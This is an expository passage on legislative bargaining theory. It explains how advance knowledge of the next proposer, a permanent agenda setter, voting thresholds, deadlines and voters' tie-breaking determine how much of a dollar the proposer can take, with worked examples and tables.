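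The result is the same for nearly all default payoffs. If Alice's default is lower than Bob's, it must be below 50 cents, because the defaults add up to at most a dollar. Carol would buy Alice's vote in round three and keep more than half, so Bob would also prefer Alice's vote to Carol's in round two. If Bob's default is lower, Carol would buy his vote in round three and leave Alice with nothing, so Alice would accept zero in round two and Bob would take everything. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2019) work through this case with defaults of 60, 30 and 10 cents in *Identifying and Exploiting Weak Coalition Partners in Legislative Bargaining*.

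Even a very large default does not help Carol. If the defaults are 5 cents for Alice, 10 for Bob and 85 for Carol, she would keep 95 cents if the game reached round three, yet she accepts a share of zero in round one.

The only exception is a default of 50 cents each for Alice and Bob and nothing for Carol. Carol then has to pay 50 cents for a vote in round three. If she would buy Alice's, Bob has to pay 50 cents for either Alice's or Carol's vote in round two, and he may choose Carol's. In that case, Bob and Carol each expect 50 cents if Alice's proposal fails, so Alice has to pay 50 cents for either vote and keeps only half the dollar. This equilibrium requires Carol to choose Alice over Bob, and Bob to choose Carol over Alice, when the prices are equal. If Alice's default falls by one cent, she keeps the whole dollar again.

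Defaults matter more when there are fewer rounds. Suppose the defaults are 20, 30 and 10 cents. With one or two rounds, Alice has to pay Carol 10 cents and keeps 90. With three rounds she keeps the whole dollar, and adding more rounds in the same rotation changes nothing.

### The general result

Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, prove that the first proposer takes the whole dollar if, in every round, the players can rule out at least q players as the next proposer. Here q is the number of votes needed to pass a proposal, including the proposer's own, and is less than the number of players n. The result holds in every subgame perfect equilibrium if there is a last round, and in every Markov equilibrium if there is none. It assumes that everyone gets nothing if no proposal ever passes. The players may differ in patience and in their chances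 of proposing.

Under majority rule, q is (n + 1)/2. With three players, the condition requires them to rule out two as the next proposer, which amounts to knowing who it will be. In a legislature of 101, narrowing the next proposer to 50 candidates is enough, because that rules out the other 51 members. A slightly weaker condition also works, in which the players rule out (n − 1)/2 members other than the current proposer, because she doesn't have to buy her own vote.

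Several procedures meet the condition. A legislature might draw each proposer at random but announce the name one round early, or its members might take turns in a fixed order. Parties might also take turns, as long as none of them has a majority and each legislator cares only about her own share.

If the game has a last round, the proof is by backward induction. The last proposer takes everything. One round earlier, anyone who cannot be the last proposer expects nothing if the proposal fails, so they will accept any positive amount. There are enough such people to pass a proposal, so the proposer takes everything in that round too, and the argument repeats back to round one. Even a responder who is certain to propose two rounds from now gains nothing from it, because the next proposer will already have taken the dollar.

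This part of the theorem holds without a Markov restriction. When the round-two proposer is known in advance, she pays nothing for any vote, so she cannot reward or punish a responder through her choice of partner, as she could with a random draw.

The proof for the game with no last round shows that any positive price for a vote would have to keep growing. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol take turns forever, δ is 0.9, and the cheaper vote costs Alice 10 cents. Carol cannot propose next, so her vote costs at least 10 cents only if she expects at least 11.1 cents from Bob. Bob would pay her that much only if Alice's vote cost him at least as much. Alice cannot propose right after Bob, so she must expect at least 12.3 cents from Carol. The price rises by a ninth each round, and in round 23 somebody would have to pay more than a dollar for one vote, which is impossible, so the price in round one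 must be zero.

The argument fails at δ = 1, because the price of a vote no longer has to grow. Each proposer could split the dollar evenly with the player whose turn comes next. If Alice's proposal failed, Bob would keep 50 cents and give Carol 50, so Alice would have to pay 50 cents for either vote. This pattern also explains the exception in the three-round game. The default of 50 cents for Alice, 50 for Bob and nothing for Carol is what Alice would propose if the pattern continued into a fourth round.

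Positive defaults need not protect the responders in larger groups either. Ali, Bernheim and Fan show that the first proposer still takes everything under majority rule when the next proposer is known, the players are very patient, and there are at least seven players and three rounds. They assume that no two defaults are equal and that the defaults of any bare majority add up to less than a dollar.

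The paper's *Supplementary Appendix* gives the proof, which is easiest to follow with seven players, where a proposer needs three votes besides her own. In the last round she buys them from the three others with the lowest defaults, and the remaining three get nothing. One round earlier, those three will vote yes for nothing. If the proposer is one of them, she has to buy one more vote, from one of the two players with the lowest defaults. Two rounds before the last, only those two players and the next proposer can expect any money. At least four players expect nothing, so even if the current proposer is one of them, the other three will vote yes for nothing and her proposal will pass.

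### What the next proposer cannot promise

The first proposer benefits because the next one cannot commit to a generous offer. Suppose, in the game with Alice, Bob and Carol, that Bob could commit to giving Carol 51 cents in round two and keeping 49. Carol would then refuse anything under 51 in round one, so Alice would buy Bob's vote for 49. Bob would gain 49 cents from his promise. But Carol knows that, without a way to enforce the promise, Bob would prefer a cheaper partner once his turn came.

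Ali, Bernheim and Fan find that in the endless game, the first proposer still takes the whole dollar as players who dislike inequality become very patient, provided that they mind being ahead only moderately. Refusing an offer of nothing does not make the division fairer, because the next proposer would take the whole dollar instead. In a one-round game, the same responder would reject an offer of nothing, because a refusal leaves everyone equally with nothing.

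Ali, Bernheim and Fan describe the equilibrium as simple because the players only have to expect every proposer to demand everything. A player who expects this can easily see that refusing is pointless. But in the three-round example, the players form this expectation only by reasoning back from Carol's turn, and anyone who judges by the default payoffs may pick the wrong partner. Agranov and colleagues designed their experiment around this difficulty.

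The theorem also suggests a drawback of announcing proposers early. Before the first draw, three equally placed players each expect a third of the dollar whether or not the legislature publishes a calendar of proposers. With a calendar, however, one of them will get everything. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2014), in an earlier version of *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, consider very patient players whose utility is the square root of the money they receive. They calculate that taking part is worth as much to each player as 20 cents for certain without a calendar, but only about 11 cents with one.

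As evidence, Ali, Bernheim and Fan cite Berry and Fowler's finding that committee chairs in the US Congress have much more influence than most members. This is weak support for the theorem, because a chair usually keeps the position for years and her influence may come from expecting to control later proposals as well. Under the theorem, a proposer gets the whole dollar even if she will never propose again.

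### Knowing only who will not be next

Agranov and colleagues also solve a three-round game with less advance knowledge. Each round's proposer is drawn at random with equal chances, all defaults are zero and δ is 1. Before each proposal except the last, the players learn the name of one randomly chosen person who will not propose in the next round. When potential partners would accept the same minimum share, the proposer chooses between them at random.

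The round-three proposer takes the whole dollar. In round two, there are two cases:

- With probability 1/3, the person named is the proposer herself. Each responder then has an even chance of proposing last, so a vote costs 1/2 and she keeps 1/2.
- With probability 2/3, the person named is a responder. That responder expects nothing, so the proposer keeps the whole dollar.

On average, the round-two proposer gets 5/6 of the dollar and each responder gets 1/12.

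In round one, if the person named is the proposer, each responder has an even chance of being the next proposer. A vote then costs 1/2 × 5/6 + 1/2 × 1/12 = 11/24, and the proposer keeps 13/24, or 54.2 cents. If the person named is a responder, that responder expects only 1/12, so the proposer keeps 11/12, or 91.7 cents. Her average share is

1/3 × 13/24 + 2/3 × 11/12 = 19/24,

or 79.2 cents. (Agranov and colleagues print 55/72, or 76.4 cents, but their own figures add up to 57/72, which is 19/24.) With no advance knowledge, she would keep 66.7 cents. Partial knowledge therefore helps the first proposer on average, but it hurts her if she turns out to be the one who cannot propose next.

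For three very patient players and no last round, Ali, Bernheim and Fan give a formula that covers different amounts of knowledge. Before each proposal, the players learn everyone's chance of proposing next. The set of three chances is always the same, but who gets which chance is random. If λ₁ is the lowest chance and λ₂ the second lowest, the first proposer's average share is

(3 + 2λ₁ + λ₂) / (3 + 6λ₁ + 3λ₂).

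If all three chances are 1/3, this gives 66.7 cents, the same as in Baron and Ferejohn's game. If one player has no chance and the others have equal chances, it gives 77.8 cents, and if the next proposer is certain, it gives the whole dollar. Even with chances of 1, 1 and 98 percent, the first proposer expects 98 cents.

In a very large legislature with majority rule and patient members, the first proposer gets 50 cents if members can't rule anyone out as the next proposer. She gets 60 cents if they can rule out a quarter of the members, 75 cents if they can rule out 40 percent, and the whole dollar if they can rule out half. Each additional member ruled out adds more to her share than the one before.

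### When past proposers have to wait

In *Recognition without Replacement in Legislative Bargaining*, Kim (2019) studies a rule under which the players also know something about the next proposer, but the first proposer is worse off. A random draw picks each proposer from the players who have not yet had a turn. Once everyone has proposed, all become eligible again. Kim likens this to "one bite at the apple" in legislative debate.

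With three players, three rounds and δ = 1, the player who proposes in round three takes everything. In round two, the first proposer expects nothing from round three because she has already had her turn, so the round-two proposer wins her vote without offering her anything and also takes everything. In round one, each responder has an even chance of being the round-two proposer, so the first proposer pays one of them 50 cents for a vote and keeps the other 50.

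A fourth round, in which all three players are eligible again, raises the first proposer's share. The round-three proposer must then pay a third of the dollar for a vote. If the round-three proposer picks a partner at random, the first proposer expects 1/6 from that round, which is the price of her vote in round two. The round-two proposer therefore keeps 5/6. Each responder in round one expects half of that, or 5/12, so the first proposer keeps 7/12, or 58.3 cents. Kim proves that this share stays the same with more rounds or with no last round.

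With five players, five rounds and δ = 0.9, the first proposer keeps 55 cents, compared with 64 in Baron and Ferejohn's game.

Kim's rule and Ali, Bernheim and Fan's calendar have opposite effects because they rule out different people as the next proposer. Kim's rule rules out only the first proposer, who does not need to buy her own vote. Either responder might propose next, so neither vote is cheap. The rule also lets the round-two proposer buy the first proposer's vote for little or nothing, so the responders demand more in round one.

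A fixed rotation also makes past proposers wait until everyone else has had a turn, but the first proposer gets the whole dollar because the players know the order in advance. If Kim's legislature announced each proposer one round early, its first proposer would also get the whole dollar.

The table shows the first proposer's average share, in cents, for three players under majority rule with zero defaults. The calculations use δ = 1 for the finite games and δ just below 1 for the endless one, and assume that a proposer is equally likely to choose either of two equally cheap partners.

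| Rounds allowed (T) | Random draw, nothing known | Random draw, one non-proposer named | Next proposer known | Past proposers wait, order unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 66.7 | 78.1 | 100.0 | 58.3 |
| No last round | 66.7 | 77.8 | 100.0 | 58.3 |

### When the next proposer's vote is needed

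In the two-player game with alternating offers, Ann also knows who will propose next, but with two rounds and δ = 0.9 she keeps only 10 cents because she needs Bob's consent. In a three-player majority game, the next proposer can expect just as much as Bob if the first proposal fails, but the first proposer can leave him out and get the third player's vote without offering any money.

A first proposer therefore needs both to know who is next and to be able to do without that player's vote. With three players, δ = 0.9 and no last round, her share in the stationary equilibrium is:

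| Votes needed | Random draw, next proposer unknown | Fixed rotation, next proposer known |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40.0 cents | 36.9 cents |
| Two of three | 70.0 cents | 100.0 cents |

Under unanimity, knowing the order slightly lowers the first proposer's share, because the player who is sure to propose next can demand more for his vote. If only some players have a veto, Ali, Bernheim and Fan show that the first proposer may have to give them a share, but the remaining players still get nothing as long as q players can be ruled out as the next proposer.

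## One permanent proposer with one, two or three rounds

Under a closed rule, a voter who accepts an offer keeps it. In the main model of Ali and colleagues, an accepted division only becomes the next default, so the permanent proposer can still take the money back before round T ends. A second round cut the first proposer's share when two players took turns or a random draw picked the proposer. But a permanent proposer gains from a second round, and a third is enough to give her the whole dollar. The published version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), has the same model and main theorems.

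### How much the proposer can take

The legislature has a proposer, who has no vote, and n voters, where n is odd. The game starts from a default division that the players take as given. Players do not discount future payoffs, and in the equilibrium described here voters accept when they are indifferent.

In the last round the proposer needs (n + 1)/2 votes, and a voter accepts any division that leaves his share intact. The votes of those with the smallest shares cost her the least, so she leaves their shares alone and adds to her own everything held by the (n − 1)/2 voters with the largest shares. Ali and colleagues call this operation β, and write β(x) for the division it produces when the current default is x.

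With three voters, β takes from one voter at a time. Suppose Alice starts with 40 cents, Bob with 30, Carol with 20 and the proposer with 10. Applying β once gives the proposer 50 cents, twice gives her 80, and three times gives her the dollar. These are also her equilibrium shares with one, two and three rounds. Her advantage over an equal share of 25 cents is therefore 25, 55 and 75 cents.

### Why farsighted voters pass the proposals

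In each round the proposer applies β to the current default. The voters know this, so they compare the final division they would get if her proposal passed with the one they would get if it failed. The table lists those divisions in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, proposer. For a given T, the comparison is the same in every round.

| Rounds allowed (T) | Final division if the proposal passes | Final division if it fails | Alice | Bob | Carol |
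|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 30, 20, 50 | 40, 30, 20, 10 | Loses 40 | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| 2 | 0, 0, 20, 80 | 0, 30, 20, 50 | Indifferent | Loses 30 | Indifferent |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 20, 80 | Indifferent | Indifferent | Loses 20 |

No voter ever gains. In each game one voter loses and votes no, and the two who are indifferent outvote him or her.

With one round, the proposer asks for Alice's 40 cents. Alice votes no, but Bob and Carol keep their money either way and vote yes. The proposer cannot ask for more, because Bob or Carol would then lose money too and vote no with Alice.

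With two rounds, the first proposal again takes Alice's 40 cents, but this time Alice votes for it. If it failed, the proposer would repeat it in round two and Bob and Carol would pass it, so Alice gets nothing either way. Bob votes no, although the proposal leaves his 30 cents alone, because if it passes he will be the best-off voter in round two and will lose them then. Carol ends up with 20 cents either way and votes yes. In round two the proposer takes Bob's 30 cents, and Alice and Carol again vote yes while Bob votes no.

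With three rounds, only Carol objects from the start. If the first proposal fails, two rounds remain, which is enough for the proposer to take Alice's and Bob's money but not Carol's. If it passes, the proposer has time to take Carol's 20 cents too. Alice and Bob end with nothing in both cases, so they outvote Carol in all three rounds.

Foresight changes who votes yes but doesn't protect anyone, because short-sighted voters, who look only at the proposal in front of them, would pass the same three proposals. Bob and Carol would pass the first, Alice and Carol the second, and Alice and Bob the third.

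Alice and Bob could keep their 40 and 30 cents if they both refused every proposal in all three rounds. But Bob has no reason to honor this agreement in round three, when the proposer wants only Alice's money and could pay him an extra cent for his vote. Ali and colleagues leave open how much voters could gain by forming blocs that prevent the proposer from playing them off against each other.

With three rounds, the proposer could also demand the whole dollar at once, since Alice and Bob would face the same choice as before. With two rounds, foresight does limit how fast she can move, and she has to take Alice's money first and Bob's second. If she opened by demanding the 80 cents she will eventually get, Bob and Carol would vote no, because once that division became the default, she would use the last round to take Carol's 20 cents as well. She would then end up with only 50 cents.

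The proposer would get the same shares under a closed rule. In the three-round game, she would demand the whole dollar in round one, and Alice and Bob would accept because they would get nothing in the two-round game that follows a rejection. Ali and colleagues prove this equivalence for any finite set of policies over which everyone has strict preferences. The contrast with Baron and Ferejohn's game therefore comes from the proposer being permanent, since in their game a responder who votes no may get to propose next.

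### Manipulability

The result extends beyond dividing money. Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the proposer's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority of voters strictly prefer. They prove that, with enough rounds, the proposer gets her favourite policy from every starting default if and only if the decision is manipulable. When there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, the number of rounds she needs is at most one less than the number of policies. When policies vary continuously, the general theorem shows that she can get as close to her favourite as she likes.

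An example with four policies shows that the proposer does not need indifferent voters. The proposer ranks the policies w, x, y, z, from best to worst. The three voters have these rankings:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

A majority prefers y to z, x to y and w to x. Starting from z, the proposer can move to y, then x, then w in three rounds. If her first proposal fails, the two remaining rounds lead only to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote yes every time. The legislature ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z.

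The proposer benefits here from choosing each proposal as she goes. Earlier work on agenda control usually assumed that she had to announce the whole list in advance. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that farsighted voters then limit what she can reach. With such a list she could get x in this example, but not w.

A decision about a single number is usually not manipulable. Suppose the legislature sets a tax rate, and everyone prefers rates closer to their own ideal. The median voter wants 20 percent and the proposer wants 40. If the default is 10 percent, the proposer can get 30 in one round, because the median voter finds 30 no worse than 10. Further rounds do not help her, because a majority prefers 30 to anything higher.

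Dividing a dollar is always manipulable. If the proposer does not have the whole dollar, she can take money from a voter who has some and share it among herself and all the other voters, so that everyone but that voter is better off. Adding money to another decision makes it manipulable too. If the tax bill also contained funds to divide, the proposer could take them from one voter to pay the others to accept a higher rate. Ali and colleagues conclude that proposers benefit from attaching local spending to unrelated bills, even if nobody else gains in the end.

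### Why three rounds are enough

Four people can divide 100 cents in 176,851 ways, so a limit based on the number of policies would be of little use here. Ali and colleagues prove a much stronger result for what they call distribution problems, in which the players share something scarce and a player's gains can be passed on to the others. Under majority rule, the proposer gets everything with three rounds, whatever the starting default and number of voters, as long as tie-breaking is not capricious.

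The number three comes from how many voters the proposer can do without. Under majority rule she can do without (n − 1)/2 of them, and each use of β takes their shares. Two uses take the shares of n − 1 voters, and the third takes the last voter's share. The last voter started with the least, so his share is at most 1/n of the dollar. With 101 voters, the proposer therefore has at least 99 cents after two rounds.

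If a proposal needs q of the n votes, the proposer can take from n − q voters at a time, and the number of rounds that guarantees her the dollar is n/(n − q), rounded up. With nine voters, this gives:

| Votes needed | Voters she can do without | Rounds that guarantee her the dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | No number is enough |

A two-thirds majority therefore protects the voters no better than a simple majority once there are three rounds. Unanimity does protect them, because each voter can insist on his share of the starting default. In the two-player games, a proposer who made every offer also needed the other player's consent, but she got the whole dollar only because he would get nothing if they failed to agree.

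### The last round as a take-it-or-leave-it offer

In the one-round game, Bob and Carol accept because the vote is final. If another round followed, the proposer would want to use it to take Bob's 30 cents, and he could not trust her not to. The deadline makes her last proposal a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which Ali and colleagues describe as "a bit of commitment power". The earlier rounds depend on this power, because Alice knows that Bob and Carol will accept the last offer. She therefore cannot save her 40 cents by resisting earlier, and the proposer gets her vote for nothing.

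In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2008) found that a permanent proposer may get much less when there is no fixed last round. Ali and colleagues therefore suggest that she may want to create a deadline, for example by tying a bill to the date by which the government must raise its debt limit.

The proposer still takes everything if the voters learn the number of rounds only when three remain, because three rounds are enough from any default. This result is less fragile than the last mover's gain in the alternating-offers game, where both players had to know from the start whether the number of rounds was odd or even.

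The prediction is still extreme compared with what legislatures do. Diermeier and Fong cite Brian Knight's 2005 study of transportation projects in the US Congress, which found that the right to propose was valuable but worth much less than Baron and Ferejohn's model implies. A proposer who takes everything fits that evidence even less well. Committee chairs have to deal with the same colleagues on the next bill, whereas the game ends after round T.

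### Changing proposers and the power of the last word

A permanent proposer makes both the first and last proposals, so her success does not show which one matters. Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, separate the two by letting different members propose in a known order, with each accepted proposal becoming the new default. They find that the last proposer gets all or nearly all of what she wants. With a known order, the first proposer takes everything if acceptance ends the game, but later proposers can undo her gains if acceptance only changes the default.

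Their main example is a budget made up of local projects. Suppose five members each have a project that would bring them $4 and cost every member, including themselves, about $1. The costs differ slightly, so nobody is indifferent. If there is one round and the default is to build nothing, the proposer adds two other projects to her own to win a majority. The three members who get projects gain about $1 each, and the other two lose about $3 each.

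With more rounds, the legislature builds only the last proposer's project, as long as at least four different members propose or she proposes more than once. Whatever the default before the last round, she will pass a budget that includes her own project and leaves out those of at least two other members. In the earlier rounds, those two and the last proposer form a majority that wants to cut every project but hers. She ends up about $3 better off than if the legislature had never met, and each of the other four ends up about $1 worse off.

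In an earlier version of the paper, Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2004) show that this does not require much advance knowledge in a large legislature. Suppose 101 members have projects with similar costs, each proposer is chosen at random, and nobody proposes twice in a row. If the members always know who will propose next, and learn by the start of the third-to-last round when bargaining will end, the last proposer gets her project and nothing else with at least 99 percent probability.

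The result is weaker when the members divide a fixed sum. The last proposer always gets at least half, because she needs the votes of only the less well-off half of the other members. But when at least three members propose and the last two proposers are different people, she may get any share from half the dollar to all of it, depending on how indifferent members vote. To narrow this range, Bernheim and colleagues assume that all members have the same slight bias for or against change, and let the bias shrink to zero. The last proposer then gets at least 56 cents with five members and 98 cents with 101.

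The share rises with the size of the group because the second-to-last proposer has trouble protecting money for herself. With 101 members, the last proposer needs 50 votes besides her own, so she takes everything from the 50 best-off other members. The second-to-last proposer keeps her share only if 50 other members have at least as much as she does. At least 51 people must then have at least that much before the last round, so she can keep at most 1/51 of the dollar, or about 2 cents.

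A member who proposes in both of the last two rounds takes the whole dollar. She needs only two rounds because she has a vote, while the permanent proposer in Ali and colleagues' model has none and may need three. In a three-member legislature, a proposer with a vote needs only one other, so she can take one colleague's money in each round. A proposer without a vote needs two of the three voters, so she can also take from only one per round, but she has three to take from.

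## How voters' tie-breaking limits the permanent proposer

When Alice starts with 40 cents, Bob with 30, Carol with 20 and the permanent proposer with 10, a third round raises the proposer's share from 80 cents to 100. To get the extra 20, the proposer needs Alice and Bob to pass the first proposal, but both end with nothing whether or not it passes, so neither has a self-interested reason to vote for or against it.

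### Breaking the same tie the same way

Ali and colleagues exclude capricious tie-breaking with a formal condition. They call an equilibrium non-capricious if it meets two requirements:

- The final division depends only on the current default and the number of rounds left, and chance plays no part in it.
- If a voter is indifferent between the division that would follow from passing a proposal and the one that would follow from rejecting it, he votes the same way every time he faces that choice.

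A non-capricious voter may refuse every tie or only some of them. Ali and colleagues argue that what happened before the vote should not affect his decision.

*Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), which studies votes on whether to change a voting rule, considers two other tie-breaking conventions. Under one, indifferent voters always vote against a motion, and under the other they may vote either way. Some voting rules survive under the first convention but not the second.

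### Voters who switch in the last two rounds

To show that their condition matters, Ali and colleagues construct an equilibrium that violates it. Three voters accept when indifferent in the last two rounds, but keep the default when indifferent in any earlier round. A voter who stands to gain from a proposal accepts it, and one who stands to lose rejects it. The proposer plays as before, asking in each round for everything held by the voter with the largest share (the operation β).

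The proposer still gets 50 cents with one round and 80 cents with two. With three rounds, she first asks for Alice's 40 cents. Carol votes no to protect her 20 cents, as before, but now Alice and Bob also vote no, because they are indifferent and it is still early. The proposer repeats the proposal in round two, when it passes, and takes Bob's money in round three. She ends with 80 cents, as in the two-round game.

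With four rounds, the voters face the same choice in round one. Passing the first proposal would eventually give the proposer the whole dollar, while rejecting it leads to the three-round game, where she gets 80 cents. All three vote no again. The same argument applies to any larger number of rounds, so she gets 80 cents for every T of two or more. Her advantage over an equal share stays at 55 cents instead of rising to 75.

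In the three-round game, Alice's strategy breaks the same tie in two ways, but an observer would never see her do so. In round one, she is indifferent between the proposer taking everything and Carol keeping 20 cents, and she refuses to let the proposer take everything. The ties she accepts later are about Bob's money. If the last round began with only Carol and the proposer holding money, she would face the same choice as in round one and let the proposer take Carol's 20 cents, but play never reaches that point.

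### Why no other proposal helps the proposer

The last two rounds are the same as in the non-capricious equilibrium, so the proof only needs to cover earlier rounds. Whatever default an earlier vote produces, the voters will lose their two largest shares in the last two rounds. At least two of the three voters therefore end with nothing if a proposal passes, and at least two end with nothing if it fails.

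Suppose a proposal would give the proposer more than she gets if it fails. The extra money must come from some voter, who votes no. Two of the three voters get nothing if the proposal passes and two get nothing if it fails, so at least one gets nothing either way. That voter is indifferent, so he also votes no. He is not the voter who loses money, so two of the three voters oppose the proposal, and it fails.

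For example, the proposer might offer Alice 5 cents, Bob 30 and Carol 20. The proposer would then take Bob's and Carol's money in the last two rounds and end up with 95 cents. Alice votes yes because she would keep her 5 cents. Carol votes no because she would lose 20. Bob gets nothing either way, and his no vote defeats the proposal.

There is also a shorter proof. Before the last two rounds, a voter votes yes only if he gains. At most one voter can have any money at the end, so at most one can gain. No proposal can therefore get the two votes it needs.

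### Why a small bribe fails

A tiny payment would win Alice's and Bob's votes under a closed rule, but not here. Suppose the proposer offers each of them a cent and keeps the other 98. Once this division becomes the default, she has two rounds left and will use them to take both cents back. Alice and Bob foresee this and vote no. A larger bribe fails for the same reason. The proposer would gain if she could commit to stopping after the first vote, but the rules don't allow it.

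Bribes do work in the second-to-last round. Suppose the voters refused ties there too. If the proposer's offer failed, Bob would have 30 cents and Carol 20 after the last round. The proposer could offer Alice 1 cent, Bob 30 and Carol 21. She would then take only Bob's money in the last round, so Alice and Carol would each end up a cent better off and would vote yes. A smaller bribe would always work as well, so she would have no best bribe unless the voters accepted without one. An equilibrium therefore requires them to accept this tie, which is why the voters in the counterexample change their behaviour two rounds before the end rather than one.

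### How much the voters can protect

Alice and Bob save Carol's 20 cents by refusing early ties, but gain nothing for themselves. No Markov equilibrium with two or more rounds gives the proposer less than 80 cents from this starting default, because she can propose the existing default until the second-to-last round and then use small bribes to get as close to 80 cents as she likes.

The proposer may also get any amount between 80 and 100 cents. In the three-round game, for instance, the proposer would get 90 cents if Alice and Bob accepted a tie in round one only when it would leave Carol with exactly 10. All these strategies depend only on the current proposal, the default and the number of rounds left, so the equilibria are Markov. The Markov restriction alone does not determine the proposer's share, as with Norman's continuum of divisions under random proposers.

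Under majority rule, capricious voters can keep from the proposer at most the smallest share in the starting default. This is at most a third of the dollar with three voters and about 1 cent with 101, so capricious voting substantially limits the proposer only in small groups.

Stricter voting rules give capricious voters more power. Suppose nine voters and the proposer start with 10 cents each, and a proposal needs eight of their votes, not counting the proposer's. The proposer can take money from only one voter in each round, so she needs nine rounds to get the whole dollar from consistent voters. If the voters refuse all ties before the last two rounds, she gets only 30 cents, however many rounds there are. Any earlier proposal would eventually leave at least two voters with nothing. Neither could gain from it, so both would vote no, which is enough to defeat it.

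### What consistency assumes

Non-capricious voters may break ties against the proposer, but in the last round they have to accept the ties that matter to her. Suppose the last round begins with 20 cents for Carol, 80 for the proposer and nothing for Alice and Bob. The proposer could take Carol's money by paying Alice and Bob a tiny amount each for their votes, and no later round could undo the payment. As in the ultimatum game, she has a best proposal only if they accept an offer of nothing, so in equilibrium they do.

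Consistency then requires Alice and Bob to accept the same tie in round one of the three-round game. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, in *Online Appendix to “Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature”*, prove the general result that, under consistent tie-breaking, voters' choice between two divisions in the last round determines their choice between them in every earlier round.

Voters can refuse every tie if the dollar is divided into whole cents, because there is then a smallest bribe the proposer can offer. She has to leave two voters a cent better off each time. From the usual starting default, Alice, Bob and Carol end up with 0, 31 and 21 cents after one round, 1, 0 and 22 after two, and 2, 1 and 0 after three. The table compares the proposer's share under three tie-breaking rules.

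| Rounds allowed (T) | Voters accept every tie | Voters refuse every tie, whole cents | Voters accept ties only in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 48 cents | 50 cents |
| 2 | 80 cents | 77 cents | 80 cents |
| 3 | 100 cents | 97 cents | 80 cents |
| 4 or more | 100 cents | 97 cents | 80 cents |

With three or more rounds, voters who always refuse ties cost the proposer 3 cents, while voters who change their behaviour near the end cost her 20 cents. The strong result therefore depends much more on voters being consistent than on their being friendly to the proposer.

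"Water under the bridge" is a good reason for voters to ignore earlier offers, but voters in a Markov equilibrium already ignore them. Markov strategies may still depend on the number of rounds left, which is not in the past. The condition therefore also assumes that this number should not affect a voter's choice between two final divisions. This is reasonable, but it does not follow from self-interest, because an indifferent voter loses nothing by being inconsistent.

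### A grid without ties

Ali and colleagues also prove a version of the result that requires neither consistent tie-breaking nor the Markov restriction. They replace the infinitely many possible divisions with a finite list, or grid. Every possible division must be close to one on the grid, and no player may get the same amount in two divisions on it. If the grid is fine enough and there are enough rounds, the proposer gets within a cent, or any other chosen margin, of the whole dollar in every subgame perfect equilibrium with as-if-pivotal voting. The number of rounds required depends on the margin but not on the number of divisions in the grid.

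Ali and colleagues build such a grid by choosing the divisions one at a time and avoiding any that would give a player an amount she already gets in an earlier division. A suitable division is always available nearby, because a very small change is enough to remove a tie.

The proposer can win early votes on this grid because her last proposal also has to leave a majority strictly better off. Suppose that rejecting the first of three proposals would eventually leave Alice with 0.01 cents, Bob with nothing and Carol with 20.02 cents, while passing it would eventually leave them with 0.02 cents, 0.01 cents and nothing. Alice and Bob each gain 0.01 cents if it passes, so they vote yes, and the proposer ends with 99.97 cents. These final amounts already account for her later proposals, so she doesn't take Alice's and Bob's gains back.

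A grid of whole cents does not meet the theorem's conditions. Each person can receive only 101 different amounts, so ties are common. The capricious equilibrium still exists on this grid, and the proposer still gets 80 cents.

Ali and colleagues defend the finite approach by pointing out that real budgets cannot divide a penny. But their theorem excludes grids with ties, and a budget counted in pennies has many. A grid without ties can include only one division that gives Alice nothing, whereas the problem arises because many divisions give her nothing. The theorem is more convincing if the players also care slightly about something besides their own money, since exact ties would then be rare.

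### Whether a voter has a reason to choose

Suppose Alice and Bob sympathise with Carol and value each cent she keeps at a hundredth of a cent of their own. To take Carol's 20 cents, the proposer must now pay Alice and Bob a fifth of a cent each. The proposer still gets 99.6 cents in the three-round game. Alice and Bob's sympathy does little for Carol because it is equally strong in every round, so the proposer can overcome it with the same small payment each time.

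For Carol to keep her money, Alice and Bob would need a motive that changes as the end approaches. They might hold out while there seems to be plenty of time, then give in near the deadline just to finish. This is believable, but nothing in the model explains why the change should come exactly two rounds before the end. Carol could also offer them part of her 20 cents outside the game in return for their early refusals, but the proposer would gain the same 20 cents from their votes and could match her offer.

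Consistent tie-breaking is therefore a sensible assumption if voters have even a slight, steady preference about who else gets the money, but it is hardest to defend if they care only about their own shares, as the model assumes.

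## No last round, with each accepted division as the next default

A permanent proposer gains from a deadline, because voters know she can't make another proposal after the last round. Without a last round, she can always propose taking more, so voters have to consider what she would do after each proposal passes. She may then get less than she would from a single round.

### Why voters protect each other's shares

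Diermeier and Fong study a legislature with a permanent proposer, where another round follows each vote with high probability. In that round, the proposer can seek to replace the default or leave it alone. Strategies depend only on the current default, and voters accept when they are indifferent.

In the first example, three members divide six one-dollar coins. One member makes every proposal and also votes, so she needs one other vote. The default gives her 1 dollar, Dan 2 and Eve 3.

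With one round, the proposer takes all 3 of Eve's dollars and ends with 4. Dan keeps his 2 dollars and votes yes. If another round is likely, Dan votes no, because once Eve had nothing, she would lose nothing by voting to take his 2 dollars as well, and the proposer would end with all 6. Dan therefore protects Eve's share to keep his own, although he does not care what she gets. He only needs Eve to keep 2 dollars, so the proposer can still take 1 dollar from her. Each member then has 2 dollars, and the proposer has no advantage over an equal share. She can take no more, because neither Dan nor Eve will help her take money from the other.

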